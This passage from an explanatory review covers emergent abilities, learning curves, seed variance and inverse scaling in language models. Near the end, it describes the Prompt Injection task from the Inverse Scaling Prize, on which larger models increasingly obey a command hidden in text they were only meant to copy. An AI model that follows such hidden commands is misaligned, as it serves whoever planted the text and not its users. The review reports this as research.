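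Better evidence would come from identifying a unit first and then checking whether predictions of the tokens that need it improve together. Liu and colleagues object that researchers have so far found units only after training, and that these units often don't match any skill a person would recognise.

The experiments with several seeds come closest to such a check. Baherwani and colleagues tested numbered lists, a skill from the gradient clusters, and found that models abruptly learn to continue them. The sharp curves are therefore less likely to be only noise between single runs. But the timing varied between seeds trained on the same data, so it can't depend only on how often the skill is used.

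Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model separately learns how to copy and when to copy, which would explain why it mastered different copying prompts at different times. If so, what looks like one unit may be several, and the list of units depends on how finely you divide the skills.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that a task will improve gradually if its units are far apart in the ranking, and jump if it needs a single unit or several with similar ranks. They also suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. With α = 0.34, an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten would put the required number of parameters off by a factor of about 5.6. But making the estimate would require counting the tokens that the ability helps to predict, rather than texts on the subject, and nobody can count those tokens without first deciding what the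 unit is.

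## Solvable models in which each skill follows an S-shaped curve

The quantization model assumes that a network either has a unit of knowledge or lacks it, and doesn't describe how the network acquires it during training. Nam and colleagues modeled this training in a form simple enough to solve exactly. In their model, the change from lacking a skill to having it follows from an equation, which also gives the steepness and timing of the change.

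### Why a product of two parameters produces a plateau

The model learns a version of multitask sparse parity, the problem that Michaud and colleagues built, in which each input calls for exactly one of many parity tasks. Task k, or skill k, comes up with a frequency pₖ proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Let gₖ(x) be the correct answer, +1 or −1, if the input x calls for skill k, and zero if it calls for another skill. The model's output is

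$$f(x)=\sum_k a_k b_k\,g_k(x)$$

Nam and colleagues build the functions gₖ into the model, so it doesn't have to learn which bits matter. Training only adjusts aₖ and bₖ until their product Rₖ, the strength of the skill, reaches a target S. The two factors mimic the layers of a small two-layer network, in which a signal is multiplied by one weight and then another.

Since no input needs two skills, the average squared error is a sum of separate terms, ½pₖ(S − aₖbₖ)². Gradient descent with very small steps changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of this error:

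$$\frac{da_k}{dt}=\eta\,p_k\,b_k\,(S-a_kb_k), \qquad \frac{db_k}{dt}=\eta\,p_k\,a_k\,(S-a_kb_k)$$

Here η is the learning rate. The speed of aₖ is proportional to bₖ and the speed of bₖ to aₖ, so two small parameters both grow slowly at first and speed each other up. If they start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength follows the logistic equation, which also describes an infection spreading through a closed population:

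$$\frac{dR_k}{dt}=2\eta\,p_k\,R_k\,(S-R_k) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{R_k(t)}{S}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S t}}$$

At first Rₖ grows exponentially, but from such a small value that the error hardly changes. Rₖ then rises steeply and levels off as it approaches S.

With a single parameter wₖ per skill, nothing speeds up:

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=\eta\,p_k\,(S-w_k) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{w_k(t)}{S}=1-e^{-\eta p_k t}$$

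Starting from zero, this curve rises fastest at the very beginning, so it has no plateau.

The logistic curve comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli. They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear operation between them. Such a network can compute only a linear function, but its training is nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply one another. The error stayed on long plateaus and then dropped rapidly, as it does in simulations of ordinary networks. When a two-layer network starts with small weights, it learns each pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs independently. Progress on each pattern follows a logistic curve, and the network learns stronger correlations first.

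A product of parameters doesn't guarantee a plateau. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which urges researchers to study such linear models first, points out that aₖ² − bₖ² stays constant during training. If aₖ starts out far larger than bₖ, aₖ barely moves, and the model behaves as if bₖ were its only parameter. For example, when S = 1, starting values of 0.032 and 0.032 produce an S-shaped curve, while with starting values of 10 and 0.0001 the strength rises at once, even though it starts at about 0.001 in both cases.

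### How sharp each rise is

Solving the logistic formula for time shows when the strength reaches a share x of its target:

$$t(x)=\frac{\ln\!\left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)}-1\right)+\ln\frac{x}{1-x}}{2\eta\,p_k S}$$

The second logarithm is −2.2 when the skill is at 10 percent of its final strength and +2.2 when it is at 90 percent. If the skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, the first logarithm is 6.9, so reaching 90 percent takes (6.9 + 2.2)/(6.9 − 2.2), or about 1.9, times as much training as reaching 10 percent. If it starts at a millionth, the first logarithm is 13.8 and the ratio falls to about 1.4. With one parameter per skill, the ratio is 22.

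With a smaller start, going from 10 to 90 percent still takes the same number of steps. The rise looks sharper only because the wait before it is longer.

All these times are inversely proportional to pₖ, so they grow as k^(α+1). With α = 0.6, the fifth skill takes 5^1.6, or about 13, times as long as the first. In the table, 1 stands for the time at which the first skill reaches 10 percent:

| Skill | Reaches 10% | Reaches 90%, starting at a thousandth | Reaches 90%, starting at a millionth |
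|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 25.4 | 18.1 |

On a logarithmic time axis, every skill follows the same S-shaped curve, shifted further to the right for rarer skills. Rare skills are therefore learned later than common ones, but their learning looks just as abrupt.

Nam and colleagues call training stage-like when the model finishes each skill before starting the next. If the starting strength is a millionth of the final strength, all five skills in the table stay separate. If it is a thousandth, the stages begin to overlap at the third skill. The stages eventually overlap for any starting strength, because neighbouring skills far down the list have almost the same frequency. Keeping the first 100 skills separate would require a starting strength of about 10^(−120) of the final one.

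### From single curves to scaling laws

The remaining error on a skill depends only on pₖt, the skill's frequency multiplied by the training time. Nam and colleagues use the training equation to derive the same exponents as the quantization model, α/(α+1) for training time and α for model size. They also prove what the constant factors are and when these scaling laws hold.

The version with one parameter per skill has the same exponents because its curves also depend only on pₖt. The frequencies therefore produce the power law, and the product aₖbₖ produces the plateaus.

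Nam and colleagues define compute as C = N × T, the number of skills the model has room for multiplied by the training time. The error is then roughly a sum of two terms:

$$L \approx T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)} + N^{-\alpha}$$

If one term is much larger than the other, moving compute towards it lowers the total. The best balance keeps the two in a fixed proportion, which means that T grows as N^(α+1). The model should train just long enough to learn the rarest skill it has room for. Compute then grows as N^(α+2), so

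$$N\propto C^{1/(\alpha+2)}, \qquad T\propto C^{(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+2)}, \qquad L\propto C^{-\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$$

With α = 0.34, the Chinchilla exponent for parameters, the compute exponent is 0.145. In the model, ten times the compute should go into 2.7 times as many parameters and 3.7 times as much training. These values are close to the 2.8 and 3.5 given by the original Chinchilla formula, but less close to the 3.3 and 3.1 given by the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

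When α is small, the list of skills must also be very long for the simple power law to hold. In a calculation with α = 0.1 and 50,000 skills, the error fell faster than the power law because the calculation left out later skills, which would contribute about a third of the error on an infinite list.

### Predicting five skills from one

Nam and colleagues compared the model with a two-layer network of up to 1,000 hidden neurons. The network learned five skills with α = 0.6, each depending on three relevant bits out of 32. It had to discover those bits, which are built into the solvable model, so the researchers added one constant for each resource. They fitted these constants to a network that learned a single skill, then used them to predict all five.

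For training time, the constant slows the logistic curves 22-fold. The network began to acquire each skill at about the predicted time but took longer to finish. Several neurons contribute to one skill, and each follows an S-shaped curve at its own pace, so the slowest neurons delay its completion. In a worked example with three neurons, the slowest needed about twice as long as the other two.

For data, the constant is 800 examples per skill. With ready-made skill functions, a single example would be enough. The researchers therefore split each function into 800 components that the model has to fit separately. After d examples of a skill, its strength is

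$$\frac{R_k}{S}=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{d}{800}}$$

By this formula, 400 examples give 29 percent of the final strength, 600 give 50 percent and 800 give all of it. The first skill makes up 59 percent of the data and the fifth 4.5 percent, so the training set needs about 1,350 examples for the first skill to reach full strength and 17,700 for the fifth. The real network improved more abruptly than the formula predicts and gained little from a small number of examples. Nam and colleagues suspect that the network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the common ones.

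The constant for network size is four hidden neurons per skill, so a network with ten neurons should learn the first two skills completely and half of the third. In eight of ten runs, it learned the first two and between 52 and 92 percent of the third. One run learned the fourth skill instead of the third, and another learned almost none of the second.

The team also trained a small transformer on five skills with α = 0.9. The fifth skill should take about 21 times as long to start as the first, and the starting times followed the predicted power law over five runs. They didn't test the transformer with limited data or at different sizes.

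The order and spacing of the skills are weak evidence for modelling each skill as a product of two parameters. Any model in which a skill's learning speed is proportional to its frequency, including the version without a plateau, predicts the same spacing. The S-shape of the measured curves is better evidence.

The proportionality may not carry over to other training methods. In the 500-task experiment by Michaud and colleagues, rare tasks took less time to learn than it predicts. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the updates for each parameter, while Nam and colleagues used plain gradient descent for their timing experiments. The rescaling may have sped up learning on the rare tasks. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, so the spacing in those models could also be narrower.

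Having only five skills also favours the model. Nam and colleagues think a real network behaves like their model because it learns skills in separate stages, which keeps the skills from interfering with each other. With many skills, the stages overlap and this explanation no longer applies.

### A network that has to discover its skills

Ren and colleagues did without the ready-made functions. Their target is a sum of P single-index functions:

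$$f^*(x)=\sum_{p=1}^{P} a_p\,\sigma(v_p\cdot x)$$

Learning skill p means finding the hidden direction vₚ, and aₚ sets how strongly that skill affects the answer. The inputs are d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the directions are all perpendicular to each other. The function σ is symmetric about zero, with an information exponent above 2, so each skill has a long plateau. The learner is a two-layer network with m neurons that starts from tiny random weights. Both layers train together, using a new example at every step.

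Ren and colleagues prove that in such a network, several neurons rarely move towards the same direction, and one neuron is rarely pulled towards several. While the weights are tiny, the neurons barely affect one another. Once a neuron has found a direction, the matching term disappears from the error, so that direction no longer attracts the other neurons.

The order depends on both the strength of each direction and its starting overlap with the neurons. When σ has an exponent of 4, the network first learns the direction in the neuron-direction pair with the largest product of aₚ and the squared starting overlap, then moves on to the remaining pair with the largest product. A weak direction can therefore be learned before a stronger one if a neuron happens to start close to it.

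Having to search also makes each rise much sharper. With an exponent of 4, the squared overlap u grows approximately as

$$\frac{du}{dt}\approx 8\,a_p\,u^2(1-u)$$

Early growth is proportional to u², whereas early logistic growth is proportional to u. If u starts at 1/2,048, a typical value in 2,048 dimensions, it takes only 0.7 percent longer to reach 90 percent than to reach 10 percent. A logistic curve with the same start takes 81 percent longer to reach 90 percent than to reach 10 percent.

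The plateau's length also depends far more on the starting strength in the equation for u than in the logistic equation. Starting at a millionth of the final strength instead of a thousandth makes the logistic plateau about 2.5 times as long, while the same thousandfold reduction makes the plateau in the equation for u about a thousand times as long.

To get a scaling law, Ren and colleagues let the strength of direction p fall as p^(−β), with β above one half. The network finds direction p after a time proportional to p^β, and finding it removes an error proportional to p^(−2β). The error left after the first p directions is proportional to p^(−(2β−1)), so it falls over time as t^(−(2β−1)/β). A network with m neurons can find about m directions, apart from logarithmic factors, so the error falls with width as m^(−(2β−1)). Balancing time and width gives a compute exponent of (2β − 1)/(β +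 1).

With β = 0.8, each skill contributes to the error in the same proportion as in the model by Nam and colleagues with α = 0.6, which makes the two easy to compare:

| | Nam and colleagues, α = 0.6 | Ren and colleagues, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Later skills are | Rarer | Weaker |
| Error removed by skill k | k^(−1.6) | k^(−1.6) |
| Time to learn skill k | k^1.6 | k^0.8 |
| Exponent for training time | 0.375 | 0.75 |
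| Exponent for model size | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.23 | 0.33 |

The time exponents differ because halving a skill's frequency halves both its share of the error and its learning speed, whereas halving its strength cuts its share of the error to a quarter but only halves its learning speed. Knowing how much each skill contributes to the loss is therefore not enough to predict how quickly the loss will fall.

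The exponent of 0.75 holds for a fixed learning rate. Finding weaker directions among noisy examples requires smaller steps, and so more of them. Choosing the learning rate to suit each training budget gives an exponent of (2β − 1)/(2β), or 0.375, for the number of examples, the same as in the other model.

Ren and colleagues tested the compute exponent in a simulation with 1,024 directions in 2,048 dimensions and networks of different widths. The slope was close to the predicted one third but slightly steeper, because the number of directions was finite. They trained on the exact average error, so they didn't test how noise from individual examples affects learning.

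The simulation is also far outside the range the proof covers. Even with only ten directions and ten neurons, the proof requires more than 10²⁴ input dimensions, ignoring constant factors. The agreement suggests that the result holds well beyond that range, but only for artificial targets of this kind.

### Skills that depend on one another

Both models treat skills as independent. Nam and colleagues assign one skill to each input, and Ren and colleagues make all the directions perpendicular. This allows each skill to have its own curve, but it is a doubtful assumption for language. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent complex interactions between skills. Liu and colleagues followed language models through training and found that they usually learned combined tasks no earlier than the component tasks.

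*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) presents a model that includes such dependence. The user supplies the frequency of each skill and a graph of prerequisites, which can form a hierarchy, and the model computes the learning curves. Let uᵢ be the share of skill i that the network has not yet learned. If skill k requires both i and j, a factor Bₖ holds back its learning:

$$B_k=(1-u_i)^{\gamma}(1-u_j)^{\gamma}$$

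If either prerequisite is enough, Bₖ is the larger of the two factors. The exponent γ sets how complete a prerequisite has to be. With γ = 4 and both prerequisites 80 percent complete, Bₖ is 0.17 if the skill needs both and 0.41 if it needs only one.

The paper describes the model as a first step that is not expected to capture every detail of real training. The model can only predict learning curves from a known graph. For a language model, nobody knows the graph or the frequencies, so researchers would have to infer them from the curves.

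Prerequisites can delay even a common skill and make its arrival look more sudden. Suppose every skill in the table of logistic curves starts at a thousandth of its final strength, and skill 2 can't start until skill 5 is 90 percent complete. Skill 2 then reaches 10 percent at time 28.4 and 90 percent at time 31.2, a ratio of 1.1, compared with 1.9 without the prerequisite. A forecaster who knew only skill 2's frequency would expect it to reach 90 percent at time 5.9.

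## Chance: when training runs of the same size either succeed or fail

Two networks of the same size, trained on the same text with the same settings, can end up with different abilities. The random seed sets a run's starting weights and the order of its data, and both affect what the network learns. For example, Baherwani and colleagues found that some small Pythia models learned to copy a string of numbers, while others of the same size never did.

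Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* that luck of this kind explains many sudden abilities. They revised the paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML under the title *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They found that runs of the same size often have bimodal results, with one cluster of runs that learned a skill and another that didn't. Larger models are more likely to learn the skill, and this probability can rise gradually with size. But researchers usually train only one model per size, so a plot of their results jumps wherever a failed run is followed by a successful one at the next size.

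### A steady average and a jumpy sample

Let p be the probability that a run of size s succeeds, m₁ the mean score of successful runs and m₀ the mean score of failed ones. The average over all runs is

$$\bar{A}(s) = p(s)\,m_1(s) + \bigl(1-p(s)\bigr)\,m_0(s)$$

As an invented example, suppose successful runs score 90 percent and failed ones 5 percent at every size, and only the odds change:

| Size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score | Standard deviation between runs |
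|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 14% | 5% | 26 points |
| 2 | 0.40 | 39% | 5% | 42 points |
| 3 | 0.70 | 65% | 90% | 39 points |
| 4 | 0.95 | 86% | 90% | 19 points |

The average score rises by 21 to 26 points with each increase in size. The most common score jumps from 5 to 90 percent between the second and third sizes, where the chance that a run succeeds passes one half.

A team that trains one model at each of the four sizes will see a clean jump from failure to success, with no later failure, about 75 percent of the time. The jump comes at the second size in 24 percent of all cases, at the third in 36 percent and at the fourth in 15 percent. In another 21 percent, a model fails although a smaller one succeeded. In the rest, all four models succeed or all four fail. If two teams each see a clean jump, they will place it at different sizes 63 percent of the time, even though they trained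 identical models on identical data.

### Hundreds of seeds on counting and addition

Zhao and colleagues measured these distributions on two tasks small enough to repeat many times. In the counting task, a transformer receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers and writes the digits of the answer in reverse order, with markers that show which digits belong together. They trained models of each size with 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

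Both tests used sequences longer than any in training. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to write 60. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and had to add numbers with 40. A network can therefore perform perfectly in training with a method that fails on longer sequences.

At many model sizes, exact-match scores on addition fell into two clusters, one high and one low. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average rose more smoothly. The team counted a run as successful if it got more than 20 percent of the sums right. Both the share of successful runs and their mean score rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change between two and three layers.

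To imitate the usual way of plotting scale, the researchers also drew a separate curve across network sizes for each seed in the counting task. Seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the highest linearity, although only the seed differed. The researchers point out that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

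An earlier workshop paper by Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024), also called *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, proposed that extra layers improve the odds of success and extra width improves the scores of successful runs. The larger study doesn't support this separation, because width also changed the odds of success.

### The minimum capacity

The smallest models trained on addition all failed. Successful runs first appeared with two attention heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied the width, and with three layers when they varied the depth. They call this point the minimum capacity for the task. The first successful runs already scored far above the failures, so the low scores didn't rise gradually and then split into two groups. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded.

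Having the capacity to represent a solution doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. In the counting task, every one-layer model, whatever its width, got nearly all answers right on sequences of 30 but failed on sequences of 60. A larger network can represent a general method, but a method that works only up to length 30 still fits the training data. Once both methods predict the training examples almost perfectly, switching to the general one barely lowers the training loss, so training does little to cause the switch.

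If a tenth of runs succeed at some size, a team needs 29 runs at that size for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. A team that trains only one model at each size will therefore tend to overestimate the minimum capacity.

The lucky starting weights that Edelman and colleagues studied in sparse parity offer one reason why the odds improve with size. If each of r neurons has an independent chance q of a lucky start, and one such neuron is enough, then

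$$p = 1-(1-q)^r$$

When q is small, raising the chance of success from 10 to 95 percent takes about 28 times as many neurons. The four probabilities in the invented example would correspond to widths in the ratio 1:5:11:28. So an ability could require a definite minimum capacity and still depend on luck over more than a tenfold range of sizes.

Their experiments broadly agree with the formula. They trained about 200,000 networks with 10 to 100,000 neurons on 100 to a million examples, using 50 runs per setting to estimate the odds of success. Wider networks succeeded more often. More data usually helped, but it lowered the success rate in some narrower networks. The formula is a simplification, and it covers a two-layer network learning parity, not a transformer learning to add.

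The gap between the minimum capacity for a task and the capacity for reliable success can also be small. In the counting task, at a fixed width of 512, success was impossible with one layer, but about 75 percent of runs succeeded with two. The probability of success jumped, so averaging over seeds wouldn't have smoothed the curve. However, the second layer doubled the depth, and no smaller increase was possible because layers come in whole numbers.

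### How the average can fall while successful runs improve

Under the mixture formula, a larger model can also do worse on average. Suppose the larger model's success rate is 50 percent, down from 80, while the mean score of its successful runs is 90, up from 85. If failed runs score zero, the average falls from 68 to 45.

Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern when they widened four-layer networks on the counting task. The average score first fell and then rose, which is called U-shaped scaling. The share of runs above 50 percent accuracy also fell and then rose, but the mean score of those runs kept rising. At the largest widths, the cluster of failing runs disappeared. Someone with only one model per size might have concluded that wider networks were worse at counting, without seeing that those that learned the skill were better at it.

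### Clusters under a continuous metric

Because exact-match scoring exaggerates small differences on long answers, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous metrics. One takes the lowest probability that the model assigns to any correct token in an answer and averages it over the test set X:

$$\text{minprob} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ \min_i\ P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The results still formed two clusters, clearly for addition and more loosely for counting. The team chose the weakest token because errors are rare, so an average over all tokens would hide them. This metric has no cutoff, but as with exact match, one bad token can spoil the score of a long answer.

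The researchers then tested language models. Training many from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training the whole network. The training text mixed news articles with practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in varying proportions. They used 80 seeds per condition, but only 20 per mixture for the larger model.

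MMLU results formed several clusters. With 5 percent practice questions, the weaker models formed clusters in exam loss that were not visible in their accuracy. If the scoring rule had created the clusters, one would expect the opposite. The distribution of training loss over 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so runs with nearly the same overall loss could differ in whether they had learned to take the exam.

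This is good evidence that chance matters in real language models, but the ability involved may be narrow. All the runs shared the same pretrained weights below the top layers, and those weights hold most of the knowledge the exam requires. Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden rise on MMLU to learning the answer format, so the clusters may differ mostly in whether the new layers learned to turn an answer into a letter. Replacing layers may also produce more variation than ordinary training does, or it may produce less because it leaves out the effects of chance on the lower layers.

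### A grammatical rule that some seeds never choose

The team trained small transformers from scratch to turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should move the main verb's auxiliary to the front and produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, which here gives an ungrammatical question. The training questions fit both rules. The only hint of the right rule came from statements that the model had to copy, some of which had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing".

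With 80 seeds per condition, most six-layer models scored 100 percent on sentences that distinguish the rules, but some scored zero, which means they consistently applied the wrong rule. Three-layer models formed one cluster around 70 percent and seldom followed either rule consistently, so an unlucky large model could do far worse than a typical small one. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. The split was statistically significant by Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak.

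The odds changed abruptly with the training data. When the share of copied statements with a clause in the middle reached 10 percent, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80 percent, although some seeds still scored zero. Even at 100 percent, some runs learned the wrong rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), an earlier paper on the same kind of task, found that results varied most between seeds when the training sentences were of intermediate complexity and variety.

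These results count against part of what each side says about emergent abilities. The clusters remained under a continuous loss, which suggests that the choice of metric doesn't create every jump. Runs of the same size also differed, which they shouldn't if an ability arrived at a fixed size. When a series has only one model per size, a jump can be real, in that one model has the skill and the previous one lacks it, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance. GPT-3 and LaMDA acquired arithmetic at very different sizes, and some of that difference could be luck. Nobody can say how much, because the two families also differed in data and design, and the published curves show one model per size.

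### What is known about larger models

Repeating a full training run is expensive. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, estimated that training with 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, so it used only one. *PolyPythias* (2025) later added 45 runs of small models and concluded that training is largely stable, with some exceptions.

The best test at a larger size also found little variation. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights. Final scores on the benchmarks they compared had standard deviations of 0.1 to 2 points. If a benchmark depended on a single skill that each run had an even chance of learning, its scores would vary by tens of points.

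A benchmark score can vary little between training runs even if chance determines which skills each run learns. If the score is the average of 2,500 independent skills, and a run has a 50% chance of learning each one, the score's standard deviation is only 1 percentage point. This fits what Baherwani and colleagues saw in Pythia, where models trained with different random seeds differed on individual prompts.

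The ten models also hadn't trained long enough to settle the question for MMLU. They averaged 25.9 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. When Madaan and colleagues had the models choose between full answers instead of letters, the average was 37.5 percent, so the models had learned some of the material but couldn't yet use the letter format. A separate 13-billion-parameter model improved suddenly on the standard version after about 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous metric. That was a single run, so we can't tell whether a run with another seed would have improved much earlier or later.

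Few other large training runs have been repeated, and the reports mostly give averages. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that changing only the random seed could shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent. Substantial variation remained across eight seeds when the data order was fixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary training runs of 3-billion-parameter models had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

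Three runs can show that an average is stable, but they give little information about how often a model will learn a particular skill. If all three learn it, the true success rate could still be as low as 37 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ten successes out of ten, as with the copying prompt in the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, raise that lower limit only to 74 percent. Developers usually train their largest models only once, and a skill missing from that run might be present in a second run of the same size.

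## When performance falls before it rises

A larger model's average score can fall because fewer training runs succeed, as Zhao and colleagues found on their counting task. It can also fall because the larger model has learned a rule that gives the wrong answer. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance worsens as models grow, and U-shaped scaling when it then recovers.

Both patterns can come from competition between a shallow rule and the correct one. As an invented example, take a test with two options per question, on which the shallow rule always picks the wrong option. A model answers a share d of the questions by the shallow rule and a share r by the correct rule, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

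$$r + \frac{1-r-d}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r-d}{2}$$

| Model | Shallow rule (d) | Correct rule (r) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.8 | 85% |

The medium model has learned more than the small one but scores half as much. Accuracy depends only on the difference between r and d, so a model with both at 0.4 would score 50 percent, the same as a model that guesses every time. Accuracy can therefore stay flat at the guessing level while two rules spread, and it jumps once the model drops the shallow one.

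### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes and none won a higher prize. The organisers tested the entries on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. These included private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so contestants couldn't just pick examples that suited the quirks of one public series. Hired workers agreed with at least 98 percent of the answers in every winning task. This check matters because marking right answers as wrong would also produce inverse scaling.

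McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- Strong priors. The model prefers text it has memorised to the instructions in the prompt. Asked to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", it still prefers "fonder".
- Unwanted imitation. The model copies mistakes that are common in human writing, such as errors in logic.
- Distractor tasks. The model does an easier task that resembles the real one. Asked what a beagle is not, it answers what a beagle is.
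- Misleading examples. The prompt contains correct examples that also fit a wrong rule. In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. In all the examples, good bets won and bad bets lost, but in the final question a bad bet wins or a good one loses.

The researchers inferred these causes from the design of the tasks and didn't look for the competing rules inside the models. One task, a logic test called Modus Tollens, also has a simpler explanation. The right answer to every question is "Yes", so a slight shift in preference from "Yes" to "No" can move a model's score from 100 percent to zero.

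### Six tasks that turned around

Jason Wei, who had also led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, tested the winning tasks on larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, used four sizes of Google's PaLM. The largest took about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, performance fell and then rose. On four it got worse overall, and on one it improved throughout. Ten of the tasks use accuracy, in percent:

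| Task | Wrong rule | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its outcome | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 |
| Sig Figs | Round by decimal places | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 |
| Modus Tollens | Repeat a common logical error | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 |
| Resisting Correction | Fix a typo instead of copying it | 93 | 73 | 77 | 83 |
| Memo Trap | Finish a famous quote as usual | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 |
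| Negation QA | Overlook the "not" | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 |
| Redefine | Use a symbol's normal meaning | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 |
| Into the Unknown | Pick information already given | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Continue the pattern | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Copy the latest answer | 22 | 40 | 45 | 91 |

The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, tests whether a model follows a command hidden in text it should only copy. The largest PaLM model also did worse than the smallest on this task.

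Wei and colleagues explain the U-shape with distractor tasks. Small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so they guess. Medium models do the distractor task, and large models do the real one. They call this explanation speculative and didn't test it. Hindsight Neglect fits this explanation best, because its distractor rule gives the wrong answer to every question. By the formula above, d exceeded r by 0.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 20 percent, and r exceeded d by 0.77 at 540 billion parameters.

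The recovery was weaker than the count of six suggests. The largest model beat the smallest only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. On Sig Figs, Memo Trap and Negation QA, the upturn depends on a single model. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the others, so the first increase in model size is also an increase in training data.

Changing the prompt gives some indirect support for the distractor account. A worked example shows the model that the distractor's answer is wrong, and an example with written reasoning also shows why. On Negation QA, the largest model scored 62 percent with an example that had no reasoning and 89 percent when reasoning was added to the same example. But the choice of example can matter a great deal. On Pattern Matching Suppression, the largest model scored 24 percent when each question came with a random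 example, but 0.2 percent when all questions came with the same one.

Sometimes the shallow rule comes later, and performance rises before it falls. McKenzie and colleagues tested copies of Anthropic's models saved during training. On Memo Trap and Redefine, the larger models got better and then worse. On Prompt Injection, finished models improved with training compute up to about 10²¹ FLOPs and then declined. The researchers suggest that models first learn to follow the examples in the prompt, and that the decline begins when they become good enough at following instructions to obey the hidden command.

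### The same tasks on later models

Most of these failures no longer occur. McKenzie and colleagues received some results for GPT-4, which solved nearly all of Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown and Hindsight Neglect. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100 percent with GPT-4. But on Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

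*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested nine of the prize tasks on models that reason before answering. Most of the models were near perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, and accuracy on the prize tasks mostly stayed flat or rose with longer reasoning. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on new tasks that the paper introduces. These trends concern reasoning length, not model size, so they don't directly extend the PaLM curves.

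Inverse scaling with model size still occurs elsewhere. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) tests models that process both images and text. It lists 13 subtasks on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of four model families. On one of them, reasoning across several views of a scene, this happened in all four families. Some of the others may be on the list by chance, because the paper compares many pairs of models on many subtasks.

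In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, a preprint from May 2026, Amin claims to have found a general turning point for truthfulness. Amin compares scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model chooses sensible continuations, with scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Across eight Pythia models, the correlation was −0.989. Amin argues that better reasoning comes with lower truthfulness up to about 3.5 billion parameters, and that the two improve together above that size.

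The evidence for this turning point is poor. The correlation of −0.989 includes two models above 3.5 billion parameters, and a real reversal above that size should have weakened it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the turning point runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and its upper end is beyond the largest Pythia model. A supposedly independent confirmation depends on one pair of models from another family, and Amin used that family's scores to calibrate the predicted boundary.

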